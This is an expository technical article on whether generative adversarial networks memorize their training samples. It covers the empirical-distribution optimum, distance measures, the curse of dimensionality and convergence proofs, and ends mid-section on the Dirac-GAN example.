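# Memorization of the Training Samples by GANs, and What Generalization Means for a Model That Learns a Distribution

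## What does it mean for a generative model to memorize its training samples?

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces more of the same kind. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a generative model made of two neural networks that train against each other. A generative model memorizes when it outputs the examples it learned from, or slight variations on them, instead of new ones. Training rewards a GAN for matching its examples, and a GAN that matched them perfectly could produce nothing else. Several researchers have therefore argued that a GAN, if its training converges at all, will produce only its training examples. In practice GANs make realistic images that are not in their training sets, so either the argument is wrong or training usually stops before it converges.

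*Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (Yang and E, 2021) describes the task as approximating an unknown probability distribution from n sample points, well enough to generate new samples. The unknown distribution, written P*, is the target. For face photographs, P* would have to give a probability to every set of possible pixel grids, and nobody can write it down. The model can learn about P* only from the n samples.

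*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a sample G(z). Because z is the only source of randomness, the model's distribution is the distribution of G(z) as z varies. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between two updates. One raises the discriminator's estimates for training samples and lowers them for generated ones, and the other adjusts the generator so that its samples get higher estimates. The generator never receives a training sample, only a signal that has passed through the discriminator. For this reason, Feiszli (2017), in *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models*, considered direct memorization less of an issue for GANs.

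### The memorization limit

The n training samples x1, …, xn define a distribution of their own, the empirical distribution:

P*(n) = (1/n) (δ(x1) + δ(x2) + … + δ(xn))

Here δ(xi) is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at xi. Drawing from P*(n) means picking one of the n training samples, each with probability 1/n.

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization and Memorization*, take the end state that others had argued for in GANs and write it as a limit:

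P(t) → P*(n) as t → ∞

where P(t) is the model's distribution at training time t. They call this the memorization phenomenon, and they prove versions of it for models simpler than a GAN.

The arrow stands for weak convergence, which means that for every bounded continuous function of a sample, such as the brightness of an image, the average over the model's output approaches the average over the n training samples. This notion is deliberately loose, so the memorization limit can hold for a model that never outputs an exact copy of a training sample during training. For example, a model might place a narrow Gaussian of width σ on each training sample and draw from the mixture. For any σ above zero, it will practically never output a training sample exactly, but as σ shrinks to zero, its outputs move closer to the samples and the mixture converges weakly to P*(n).

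Feiszli points out that a generator that memorizes its training samples must map large regions of latent space to nearly constant output. Because a continuous network cannot jump from one sample to the next, thin bands of latent vectors between those regions still produce blends, but their share of the probability goes to zero as memorization becomes exact. Feiszli trained two variational autoencoders (which also generate samples from latent vectors, but have no discriminator) with the same architecture on handwritten digits, one on 100 examples and the other on 60,000. Along a path in latent space between two training digits of the same class, the model trained on 60,000 examples produced a smooth series of intermediate digits, with substantial probability in the middle. The output of the model trained on 100 examples stayed constant and then cross-faded, with essentially all the probability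 at the two ends.

A generative model can memorize its training samples if it is flexible enough. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) notes that a model able to approximate any distribution can also approximate P*(n), the empirical distribution of those samples. In function fitting, a network can fit every training example exactly and still predict well, but according to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026), zero training loss in a generative model typically means reproducing the examples.

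### Copying and collapse

A model can copy a great deal and still be far from the memorization limit. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) defines a model as data-copying if, in some region of the space, its samples are systematically closer to their nearest training samples than new draws from P* are. Closeness alone proves little, because new draws also land near training samples where the data are dense.

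The words "in some region" matter because averaging over the whole space can hide copying. In *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) construct a model of a two-dimensional dataset that outputs an exact copy of a training point 40% of the time and otherwise draws from a noisy, badly fitted version of the data. On average, the outputs that fall far from the training points offset the copies, so the comparison with fresh data shows nothing wrong. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, also stress that one model can memorize in one part of the space and generalize in another.

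A model can also repeat training samples without overfitting. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes memorization caused by overfitting, which is the kind the memorization limit concerns, from memorization caused by the data distribution itself. If P* produces one image over and over, a perfect model will too.

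Mode collapse is a different failure from memorization, and the more familiar one in GANs. A mode is a cluster of similar data, such as all the handwritten sevens, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) describes collapse as a generator concentrating on a few modes while dropping others. Meehan and colleagues use two examples to distinguish it from copying. In both, the true distribution P* is an equal mixture of two Gaussians. A model that reproduces one Gaussian perfectly and ignores the other has collapsed, but it doesn't copy training samples. If a model instead draws its outputs at random from the training set, every output is a copy, even though the model has dropped neither Gaussian.

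Memorization resembles one form of mode collapse. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, distinguish dropped modes from "many-to-one" collapse, where distinct regions of latent space give the same or nearly the same output. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". A generator at the memorization limit is also many-to-one, since it maps the whole latent space to n outputs, but those outputs are the training samples, each with equal probability. When many latent vectors give the same image, someone therefore has to compare that image with the training set to tell which failure has occurred.

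### Distances between distributions

Whether a memorizing model is a good approximation to P* depends heavily on how one measures the gap. Six measures matter here.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over draws from P, of the log ratio of P's density to Q's. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a set of outcomes that has positive probability under P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the equal mixture of P and Q. It lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.69. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with the best possible discriminator, the original GAN objective equals twice this divergence minus log 4. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

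If P is a pile of sand and Q is a ditch of the same volume, the Wasserstein distance W1 is the least average distance the sand must travel to fill the ditch, and W2 is the least root mean square distance. Equivalently, W1 is the largest difference between the averages of a function under P and under Q, over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1 (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024, *Statistical Optimal Transport*). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is also a largest difference in averages, but over a smaller family of functions, those of bounded norm in a space built from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are.

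*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) notes that, on a bounded domain, a sequence of distributions converges weakly to P*(n) exactly when its Wasserstein distance to P*(n) goes to zero. The choice of distance matters a lot for the narrow Gaussian bells from earlier, because their W2 distance to P*(n) goes to zero as σ shrinks, while their total variation distance from it stays at 1.

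### One memorizing model, six verdicts

Let P* be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Cut the interval into n equal cells and put one training sample at the midpoint of each. The memorizing model draws each of these n points with equal probability.

Spreading each sample's share of probability evenly over its own cell turns P*(n) into P*. No probability moves farther than 1/(2n), and the mean squared distance is 1/(12n²), so W2 = 1/(2√3 n). Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018) prove in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* that no other choice of n points gives a smaller error. The event "the outcome is one of the n midpoints" has probability 1 under the model and 0 under the uniform distribution, so the total variation distance takes its maximum value.

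| Measure | Value for n samples | At n = 100 | Worst possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1/(4n) | 0.0025 | 1 |
| W2 | 1/(2√3 n) | 0.0029 | 1 |
| MMD, kernel min(x, y) | 1/(2√3 n) | 0.0029 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KL(P* ‖ P*(n)) | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A model that only reproduces a hundred memorized points scores nearly perfectly on the first three measures and as badly as possible on the other three. More data improve only the first three scores. Even with a million samples, the total variation distance is still 1.

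Both groups are right. Using the list of points instead of the true distribution adds an error of at most 0.0025 for someone who only averages gently varying functions, but the model will never produce a number that is not on the list for someone who wants one.

Even spacing makes the distance unusually small, though. Samples drawn at random bunch up and leave gaps, and a direct calculation gives a mean squared W2 distance of 1/(6n). At n = 100 that is a typical distance of about 0.04, fourteen times the figure for the midpoints. This is still small, but only because the dimension is low.

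### The curse of dimensionality

A photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and n points leave almost all of such a space uncovered. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a short argument that starts with a ball of radius r around each training sample. In d dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to r^d, so n balls cover at most a constant times n·r^d. If we choose r so that this equals half of the probability in P*, then r is proportional to n^(-1/d). The other half lies farther than r from every sample, so it must travel at least that far to reach one. W2(P*, P*(n)) can therefore shrink no faster than roughly n^(-1/d).

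Halving the error in d dimensions then takes about 2^d times as many samples. That is a factor of 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10^30 in a hundred. Placing the points cleverly would not help, because the argument depends only on how many there are. Weed and Bach state their lower bound for any distribution supported on at most n points.

In *Generalization and Memorization*, Yang and E estimate that the theory would require far more than 10^(512×512) samples for BigGAN, an image GAN trained on at most 10^7 images of 512 × 512 pixels. This estimate is too high because it treats every pixel as a free dimension. Weed and Bach show that the rate at which error falls with sample size depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which samples vary, which can be far lower than the number of pixels. The curse of dimensionality is then milder but still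 present, since at an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples.

In the worst case, this bound also applies to models that don't memorize. If P* may be any distribution on the unit cube, every algorithm has a worst-case expected squared W2 error of at least order n^(-2/d), a result that Yang and E cite in their GAN paper. But an algorithm that fits a Gaussian can learn a Gaussian target from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d. A model that has converged to P*(n) has an error of at least order n^(-2/d) for every target that has a density, including the Gaussian and the uniform.

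*Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) contrasts Wasserstein distance, which suffers from the curse of dimensionality, with MMD, which does not. With a kernel whose values never exceed 1, the expected squared MMD between P* and P*(n) is at most 1/n in any number of dimensions. A model that memorizes ten thousand training images is therefore within about 0.01 of the target in MMD, while its W2 distance may have barely decreased. Yang and E chose W2 to score their simplified GAN for this reason. The W2 error of any model close to P*(n) falls slowly with n in high dimension, so an error that falls quickly cannot come from memorizing.

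## Why does the GAN objective favour the training samples, and what do finite networks change?

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, they proved that the best possible generator reproduces the unknown target distribution P*. If we replace P* with the training samples, the same proof shows that the best possible generator copies those samples. But the proof assumes that the networks can compute any function, which real, finite networks can't do.

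### The best discriminator

The two networks compete over one quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over draws x from P* in the first term and over latent vectors z in the second. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for x. Updates to the discriminator raise V, and updates to the generator lower it.

Hold the generator fixed, and write p*(x) and p_G(x) for the densities of the target and of the generator's distribution P_G. Each point x contributes p*(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and an unlimited discriminator can choose D(x) separately at every point. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks where a/y = b/(1 − y), which is at y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

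D(x) = p*(x) / (p*(x) + p_G(x))

Its value is 1/2 wherever real and generated samples are equally common, and 1 wherever only real ones occur. Substituting it into V leaves a cost that depends on the generator alone:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JS(P*, P_G)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum of the objective is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, and only a generator that reproduces P* exactly reaches it.

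### Replacing the target with the training samples

Nobody can compute an average over P*, so training averages over the n training samples instead. The derivation still works, with probabilities in place of densities. If q_i is the probability that the generator outputs the training sample x_i exactly, the best discriminator gives 1/(1 + n·q_i) at x_i and 0 at every output that is not a training sample. With this discriminator, the objective becomes −log 4 + 2 JS(P*(n), P_G), where P*(n) is the empirical distribution, and it reaches its minimum only when P_G equals P*(n).

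A generator that has learned the true distribution perfectly now gets the worst possible score. If P* has a density, such a generator produces an exact copy of a training sample with probability zero, so the divergence is log 2 and the cost is 0.

A continuous generator always produces a few blends of training samples, so it can't reach the minimum of the GAN objective, but it can get as close as we like.

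The memorization argument follows in one line from the theorem in the original GAN paper (Goodfellow et al., 2014), but that paper doesn't make it. *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs* (Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, 2018), which shares Goodfellow as an author, nevertheless credits the argument to the 2014 paper. The 2014 theorem concerns the data-generating distribution, and even the pseudocode draws its real examples from that distribution. Finite data come up only in a practical remark that optimizing the discriminator fully at every step would make it overfit. The paper also shows generated images beside their nearest training examples as evidence that the model had not memorized the training set. The credit may come from the abstract, which describes the generator as "recovering the training data distribution". That phrase could mean either the data-generating distribution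 or the empirical distribution of the training samples.

Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, worked out the finite-sample version and wrote that it contradicts the 2014 convergence result. It would be more accurate to call them compatible, since one concerns training on P* and the other training on P*(n).

### Two training samples

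In a simple example, the training set contains two numbers, 0 and 1. If the generator outputs 0 with probability q0 and 1 with probability q1, the best discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 2·q0) at 0 and 1/(1 + 2·q1) at 1. The table compares the resulting value of the GAN objective with the Wasserstein distance W1 from the generator's distribution to the training samples.

| Generator's output | GAN cost | W1 to the samples |
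|---|---|---|
| Half on 0, half on 1 | −1.386 | 0 |
| All on 0 | −0.955 | 0.5 |
| Half on 0, half on 0.9 | −0.693 | 0.05 |
| Half on 0.1, half on 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Half on 0.001, half on 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The cost depends only on how much probability sits exactly on a training sample. Moving the outputs from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.001 and 0.999 brings them a hundred times closer to the samples but leaves the cost at 0. The cost is also 0 for any generator with a continuous density, even one made of narrow bell curves that shrink towards the memorization limit. So the objective has a definite optimum, but for most generators it doesn't indicate which changes would bring them closer to it.

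Goodfellow and colleagues could prove convergence because their proof updates the distribution P_G directly, and the cost is convex in P_G. Taking a tenth of the probability from the uniform generator and placing it on the two samples lowers the cost from 0 to about −0.335, and moving more lowers it further. A network can't shift probability like this, because changing its weights moves its outputs. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) point out in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that the cost is not convex in the positions of the outputs.

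They study a generator that produces n points to match n training samples. With two samples, putting both generated points on the same sample is a local minimum: the loss there is −0.955, and it rises to −0.693 if one point moves off the sample and to 0 if both do. For general n, they prove that every arrangement with all the generated points on training samples, and at least two on the same one, is a strict local minimum. There are n^n − n! such arrangements, which for ten samples is about 9.996 billion, compared with 3.6 million that reproduce the whole training set. These local minima are cases of mode collapse, but every generated point in them is also a copy of a training sample, so in this idealized setting a generator that gets stuck in one has still memorized part of its data.

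Sun and colleagues also saw a training run enter such a trap and eventually escape it. The training data were 100 points in two clusters, around 0 and 4. At iteration 2,800 the generated points were near 0, and the discriminator's value was about 1/3 at the cluster centre near 0 and 1 at the one near 4, matching the formula's values for complete collapse onto 0.

### Repairs that lead to the same place

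*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that, because of the flat cost, the generator's gradient weakens as the discriminator improves. When real and generated samples occupy separate regions, a perfect discriminator exists that is constant around each region, so its slope there is zero and the generator gets no signal. If the actual discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is smaller than M·ε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the outputs respond to the generator's weights. The common alternative, in which the generator maximizes log D(G(z)), gives stronger gradients early on, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the generator's updates become unstable as the discriminator improves.

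Arjovsky and Bottou froze a convolutional GAN after 1, 10 and 25 epochs and trained a new discriminator from scratch against each frozen generator. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even after 25 epochs, when the generated images looked very good. Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is that real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that barely intersect. Sinn and Rawat give the simpler explanation that a finite set of training samples never overlaps with the output of a continuous generator. Fifty batches are usually too few to go through a large image dataset even once, so the speed seems to favour the geometric explanation.

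Several changes to the objective supply the missing direction, but none changes the optimum. W1 falls steadily as outputs approach the training samples, as the table shows, and is zero only at P*(n). Adding noise to all the discriminator's inputs makes the real and generated distributions overlap, but Sinn and Rawat prove that the best generator still reproduces the training samples.

Another fix is a paired loss, which scores each generated point relative to a real one. In the two-sample case, the loss is then the same whether both points are on 0 or one is on 0 and the other is on neither sample. One point can therefore leave 0 without raising the loss and move to 1, where the loss drops. Sun and colleagues prove that, under this loss, the points can move from any arrangement to the global minimum without the loss ever rising. That minimum is again the full training set. In their two-cluster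 run, training with the paired loss escaped collapse about three times faster.

Training may not follow a downhill path in the loss even when one exists. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, prove that gradient descent on the paired loss doesn't always converge, and they add penalties on the discriminator's slope at real and generated samples. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common classes, the generator trained with the paired loss and both penalties produced all 1,000 classes, while the one trained with the classic loss and the same penalties produced 693. With a penalty at real samples only, training diverged with both losses. Each class contains many possible images, so producing every class isn't evidence that the generator copied its training samples.

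### What a limited discriminator misses

All of these results about the end point rely on a discriminator that can single out individual training samples. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Manisha and Gujar, 2018), the main problems with the 2014 analysis include that it doesn't estimate the required capacity and that it assumes the discriminator converges at every step.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, calculated how many samples are enough to make a distribution and its samples nearly indistinguishable to a discriminator with p parameters. They use the neural net distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions that any discriminator in a fixed class of networks can detect. With high probability, the neural net distance between a distribution and the uniform distribution over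 m samples drawn from it is at most ε once m is of order p·log(p/ε)/ε².

The proof first considers one fixed discriminator. The chance that its average over m samples differs from its true average by more than ε falls roughly like exp(−mε²). A discriminator network with p parameters has infinitely many possible settings, but every setting is close to one in a finite collection of about exp(p·log(p/ε)). When m is large enough that this number multiplied by that chance is small, then with high probability no discriminator in the class can distinguish the training samples from the distribution by more than about ε.

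If the training set is larger than the threshold, a generator that has learned P* and one that has memorized P*(n) get scores within about ε of each other. The objective then barely favours copying, but it doesn't penalize it either. Arora and colleagues note that more training data don't help, because the discriminator's capacity sets the limit. A generator could memorize a random part of a huge training set, ignore the rest and still get nearly the same score.

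They also prove that some generator can always fool the discriminator, provided that the generator networks can produce something close to any single point. The proof mixes about p/ε² generators, each of which may output practically one point, so the equilibrium it constructs can be a finite list of samples stored in a single larger network.

For actual image models, the threshold can be far larger than the training set. The discriminators that Huang and colleagues compare have about 24 million parameters. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring the logarithm and the constants, this gives a threshold of about 2.4 billion samples, while their face dataset, FFHQ, has 70,000. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that such a discriminator is too weak to recognize its training images. Nor does it do much to explain mode collapse at this size, since a generator that produces 2.4 billion different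 faces would not count as collapsed. However, the threshold is only an upper bound, and a generator with far fewer distinct images might fool a real discriminator.

### Discriminators designed for the generator

*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) describes a dilemma in which weak discriminators miss collapse but strong ones overfit. For example, a discriminator that can be any function with slope at most 1 measures the W1 distance. In high dimension, two separate sets of samples from the same Gaussian are far apart in W1 unless the sets are exponentially large, so this discriminator would reject even a perfect generator.

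They solve this by requiring the discriminator to separate the target only from distributions that the generator can produce. On those distributions, its neural net distance should be small only when W1 is small. They call this restricted approximability. For Gaussians, single-neuron discriminators are enough, because the neural net distance is at most W1 and, up to a constant, at least W1·σ_min/(σ_max·√d), where d is the dimension and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest standard deviations allowed.

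For generators that are invertible networks, slightly deeper discriminators can compute log p(x) − log q(x) for any two distributions P and Q in the class. The average of this function under P minus its average under Q equals KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P), so a generator that drops part of the target has a high loss. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d. A weaker version of the result holds for networks that map a small latent space into a larger data space without sending two latent vectors to the same output.

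This doesn't contradict the small-support result, because an invertible network with bounded weights always produces a spread-out density and can't produce a finite list of points. This restriction on the generator rules out memorization. The dilemma returns for any generator class flexible enough to contain P*(n), because a suitable discriminator would have to keep P* and P*(n) far apart, and a score computed from n training samples would then no longer reflect the distance to P*.

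The theorems also assume that the generator class contains the target distribution. That is doubtful for photographs, and Bai and colleagues take earlier experiments to suggest that invertible networks can't generate real data. They also tested small ordinary networks on a circle and a spiral in the plane, a case their theorems don't cover, and found that the neural net distance and W1 fell together during training. From this they conjecture that GANs lack diversity in practice because optimization falls short, not because the discriminator can't detect the problem. The traps that Sun and colleagues later found are one way optimization could fall short.

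### The generator has to learn to copy

The latent vectors drawn during training are also a finite sample. Sinn and Rawat show that when this set is fixed, an optimal generator must reproduce the training samples on those vectors, but its output on all other vectors is arbitrary.

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore treat memorization as a learning problem. Suppose that the generator already outputs a training sample, to within a small tolerance α, on each of the m_latent latent vectors used in training. How often will it output a training sample on a new latent vector? Their first theorem concerns the gap between the copying rate on new latent vectors and the rate on the training ones. The largest gap over all generators in the class is at least of order

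m_data/m_latent − √(log(1/δ)/m_latent)

with probability 1 − δ, where m_data is the number of training samples. They conclude that guaranteeing memorization on all but a small constant share of the latent space takes at least on the order of m_data latent vectors.

The theorem shows that uniform convergence fails, so the two rates cannot be guaranteed to be close for every generator in the class at once. But training produces just one generator, and the gap between its two rates may be zero. In the proof, the generators with a large gap come from altered datasets, in which some training samples have moved slightly, and none of them needs to be the generator that training on the real dataset would find.

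A generator can memorize even when uniform convergence fails for its class. Suppose a generator maps every new latent vector to the output it learned for the nearest training latent vector. If it reproduces training samples on the training vectors, it does so everywhere, even with only one latent vector per training sample. A flexible class may also contain generators that match it on the training vectors but output noise elsewhere, and these make uniform convergence fail. This failure removes one way of proving that memorization happens, but it isn't evidence against memorization. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a model biased towards piecewise constant functions might need only m_data latent vectors.

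Their second theorem instead guarantees copying. The copying rate on new latent vectors is at least 1 minus an error proportional to m_data/α² times the complexity of the generator class. That complexity usually falls as 1/√m_latent, where m_latent is the number of latent vectors used in training. If it does, the number of latent vectors that suffices grows with the square of m_data, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by sixteen. Ordinary training draws new latent vectors at every step, so the guarantee eventually applies to a generator that keeps fitting all of them.

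They tested the idea on seven regularly spaced points in the plane. They trained a GAN on a fixed set of latent vectors until its outputs matched the seven points, then gave it new latent vectors. When the fixed set was small, the new outputs formed a single blob covering all seven points. With a larger set they formed a ring, and with about 50,000 vectors they fell on the seven points. The first theorem does little to explain this result, because at 50,000 latent vectors and seven samples its positive term is about 0.0001 and the term it subtracts is about 0.004 or more, before constants. The experiment is separate evidence that this network was slow to learn to copy.

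Fifty thousand latent vectors for seven points is about 7,000 per point. Nagarajan and colleagues use a rough figure of 5,000 and estimate that memorizing 50,000 samples might take 10^8 latent vectors. When Huang and colleagues compared network designs, they stopped each run after the discriminator had seen five million real images, about 70 for every face in FFHQ. If the generator needed thousands of latent vectors per face, those runs would have ended long before it could memorize. But the estimate comes from one small network in two dimensions, and a different architecture could need far fewer latent vectors per image, or far more.

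## Has it been proved that training ends at the training samples?

The training samples minimize a GAN's objective, but training may never reach that minimum. Yang and E proved that training reaches it in a simplified GAN with no generator network, and proved almost the same result for a model with no discriminator. These proofs don't extend to a GAN made of two neural networks. One of the smallest GANs, whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each, never converges, even when its training set is a single point.

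### A GAN without a generator network

Yang and E replace the generator with a probability density p on the unit cube, which training can raise or lower at every point independently. Their discriminator is a random-feature function, which is a very wide two-layer network in which only the output weights learn:

D(x) = E[a(w, b) σ(w·x + b)]

Here σ is the ReLU function, which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. E is the average over hidden units (w, b) drawn from a fixed distribution, and a(w, b) is a unit's output weight. Functions of this kind can approximate any continuous function on the cube.

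The discriminator maximizes its average on the training samples, minus its average on the model's output, minus a penalty equal to the average squared weight. Let g(w, b) be a unit's average activation on the training samples minus its average activation on the model's output. The objective is then the average of a·g − a² over all units, which peaks at a = g/2. Putting these weights back into D gives

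D(x) = ½ K(P*(n) − P)(x)

where K stands for smoothing with the kernel k(x, y) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b)]. That is, K(P)(x) is the average of k(x, y) over draws y from P. The best discriminator is half the difference between the smoothed training samples and the smoothed model.

For this discriminator, the average on the training samples exceeds the average on the model's output by half the average of g². The average of g² is the squared MMD between P and P*(n) with kernel k, so the loss is ½ MMD². (Yang and E leave the penalty out at this step. Including it would halve the loss, and training would follow the same path at half the speed.) Gradient descent on this loss changes the density by

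dp/dt = K(P*(n) − P)

The density grows wherever the smoothed samples exceed the smoothed model, and it shrinks wherever they fall short.

This equation is linear, so it splits into independent components, one for each eigenfunction of K. Smoothing an eigenfunction only multiplies it by a number λ, and Yang and E show that every λ lies between 0 and 1. They follow the smoothed error K(P − P*(n)) because P*(n) has no density, while its smoothed version is an ordinary function. If y is the size of one component of the smoothed error, then dy/dt = −λy, so y(t) = y(0)·exp(−λt).

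| λ | Error left at t = 100 | Error left at t = 10,000 | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^-44 | practically 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 4 × 10^-44 | 69 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 37% | 6,900 |

Every component goes to zero over time, and because their squares have a finite sum at the start, the MMD to P*(n) goes to zero too. But there are infinitely many components, with eigenvalues that approach zero, so at any given time some of them have hardly changed. Small eigenvalues belong to rapidly oscillating functions, which smoothing almost cancels, and these functions are required to form a sharp peak at each training sample. In one dimension, if the kinks of the hidden units are evenly spaced across the interval, the eigenvalue λ shrinks as the fourth power of the width of the oscillations, so halving the width of the peaks takes about sixteen times as long.

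The published proof goes from MMD to weak convergence by noting that functions in the kernel space can approximate every continuous function. That step is safe for probability distributions, whose total mass is always 1. The equation above can make p negative in places, though, and the proof gives no bound on how large the positive and negative parts become. Yang and E also define a projected version of the training, which keeps p a probability density, and here a standard bound for gradient descent on a convex loss L is enough. For any density q,

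L(p at time t) ≤ L(q) + ‖p0 − q‖²/(2t)

where p0 is the initial density and ‖·‖ is the root mean square size of a function. If q is a set of narrow bumps on the training samples, L(q) is as small as we like, and the other term vanishes with time. The projected model therefore converges weakly to P*(n), whatever density it starts from.

### Training both players at once

The derivation so far assumes that the discriminator is always at its optimum. In ordinary GAN training both players move together, and Yang and E analyse this case with a different penalty, c/2 times the average squared value of D over the cube. The equations become

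dp/dt = D and dD/dt = K(P*(n) − P) − c·K(D)

The discriminator now acts as the velocity of the density. Each component of the smoothed error obeys

y″ + cλy′ + λy = 0

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. The term λy pulls the error back towards zero, and cλy′ is friction. All of the friction comes from the penalty, which continually shrinks the discriminator's values. If c = 0, the quantity y′² + λy² never changes, and the error swings back and forth forever. When the density matches the samples in one component, the discriminator is at its strongest there, so the density overshoots.

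For c between 0 and √2, Yang and E prove that a component is never larger than √2·exp(−cλt/2) times its initial size. The MMD to the samples therefore still goes to zero, although p can again become negative and the same gap remains between MMD and weak convergence. With c = 1, a component with λ = 1 takes about 7 units of time per swing, and its amplitude halves in 1.4 units. With λ = 0.0001, a swing takes about 630 units, and the amplitude takes about 22 swings to halve. The fine detail that separates memorization from a smooth fit therefore oscillates for a long time before it settles.

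### Penalties that make the loss infinite

Penalties on a discriminator's values or slopes are common in practice, but they are too weak to define a loss if the discriminator can be any smooth function. Yang and E prove that, in three or more dimensions, a Wasserstein-type loss with such a discriminator is infinite for every distribution other than P*(n). Their result covers penalties on the average squared value, on the average squared slope, and on how far the slope departs from 1 or rises above it.

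The proof uses a discriminator D with a tall, thin spike at each training sample. In three dimensions, D can rise like r^(-0.4) near a sample, where r is the distance to it, with the top cut off to keep D finite. A spike cut off at r = 10^-6 is about 250 high, and one cut off at 10^-12 is about 63,000 high. Within distance 1 of the sample, the total squared slope of either spike stays below about 10, because the steep part occupies so little volume. The discriminator can therefore raise its score on the training samples without limit while keeping its total squared slope bounded. The training samples are still the optimum, but the loss is infinite everywhere else, so it gives no direction towards them.

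A penalty on the output weights keeps the loss from becoming infinite, because a random-feature discriminator whose average squared weight is 1 never exceeds 1 on the cube. The value penalty also works when the generator and discriminator train together, since the discriminator then never reaches its optimum. Real discriminators are finite networks that take a few steps at a time, so the infinite loss is more a problem with the idealized theory than a prediction about training. The original GAN loss can't become infinite, because with the best discriminator it never exceeds 0.

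### The bias potential model

Yang and E had already studied memorization in the bias potential model, which has neither a generator nor a discriminator. It represents a density on a bounded region as

p(x) = exp(−V(x))/Z

where the potential V is a random-feature function and Z makes the total probability 1. Training maximizes the likelihood of the samples, which lowers the potential near them and raises it where the model has too much probability. The loss is convex in V, so there are no bad local minima.

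They prove that this model either converges to P*(n) or diverges, which here means that it keeps moving between several limiting distributions, each of which misses at least one training sample. In both cases, KL(P* ‖ P), the divergence from the target to the model, and the norm of V go to infinity. So if training never stops, even a model that started close to the target becomes infinitely bad as measured by this KL divergence.

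*A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* calls the divergent case exotic and expects a finer analysis to exclude it. Another inequality for gradient descent on convex losses does exclude it. At time t, the squared size of the gradient is at most its squared size at any fixed potential U, plus 1/t² times the squared distance from the initial potential to U. In this model, the size of the gradient is the MMD between the model and P*(n). We can choose U to bring the model as close to P*(n) as we like, so the MMD must go to zero as t grows. The bias potential model therefore always memorizes when it is trained by continuous-time gradient descent with unlimited hidden units.

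Yang and E also ran the model in one dimension with 25 training samples. Ordinary gradient descent memorized very slowly, so they used Adam, a faster optimizer. The model fitted the target best at iteration 160, then kept concentrating around the samples and was still doing so at iteration 1,000,000. The norm of the potential grew along with the memorization. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the peaks keep sharpening ever more slowly without stopping, but a single small run can't confirm a limit.

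### One training sample, two parameters

The proofs for both models rely on convexity, which does not hold for a real generator. Suppose that the latent variable z and the target are both uniform between 0 and 1. The generators G(z) = z and G(z) = 1 − z are both perfect, but their average is the constant ½, which is complete collapse. If the loss were convex in the generator and at its minimum for the first two, it would also be at its minimum for their average.

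Competition between the generator and the discriminator causes a separate problem. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) isolate it in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with a simple example, the Dirac-GAN. All the training data are at 0, the generator always outputs one number θ, and the discriminator is the straight line D(x) = ψx. The training set is effectively a single sample, so if the model converged to the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0, it would have memorized the training set perfectly.

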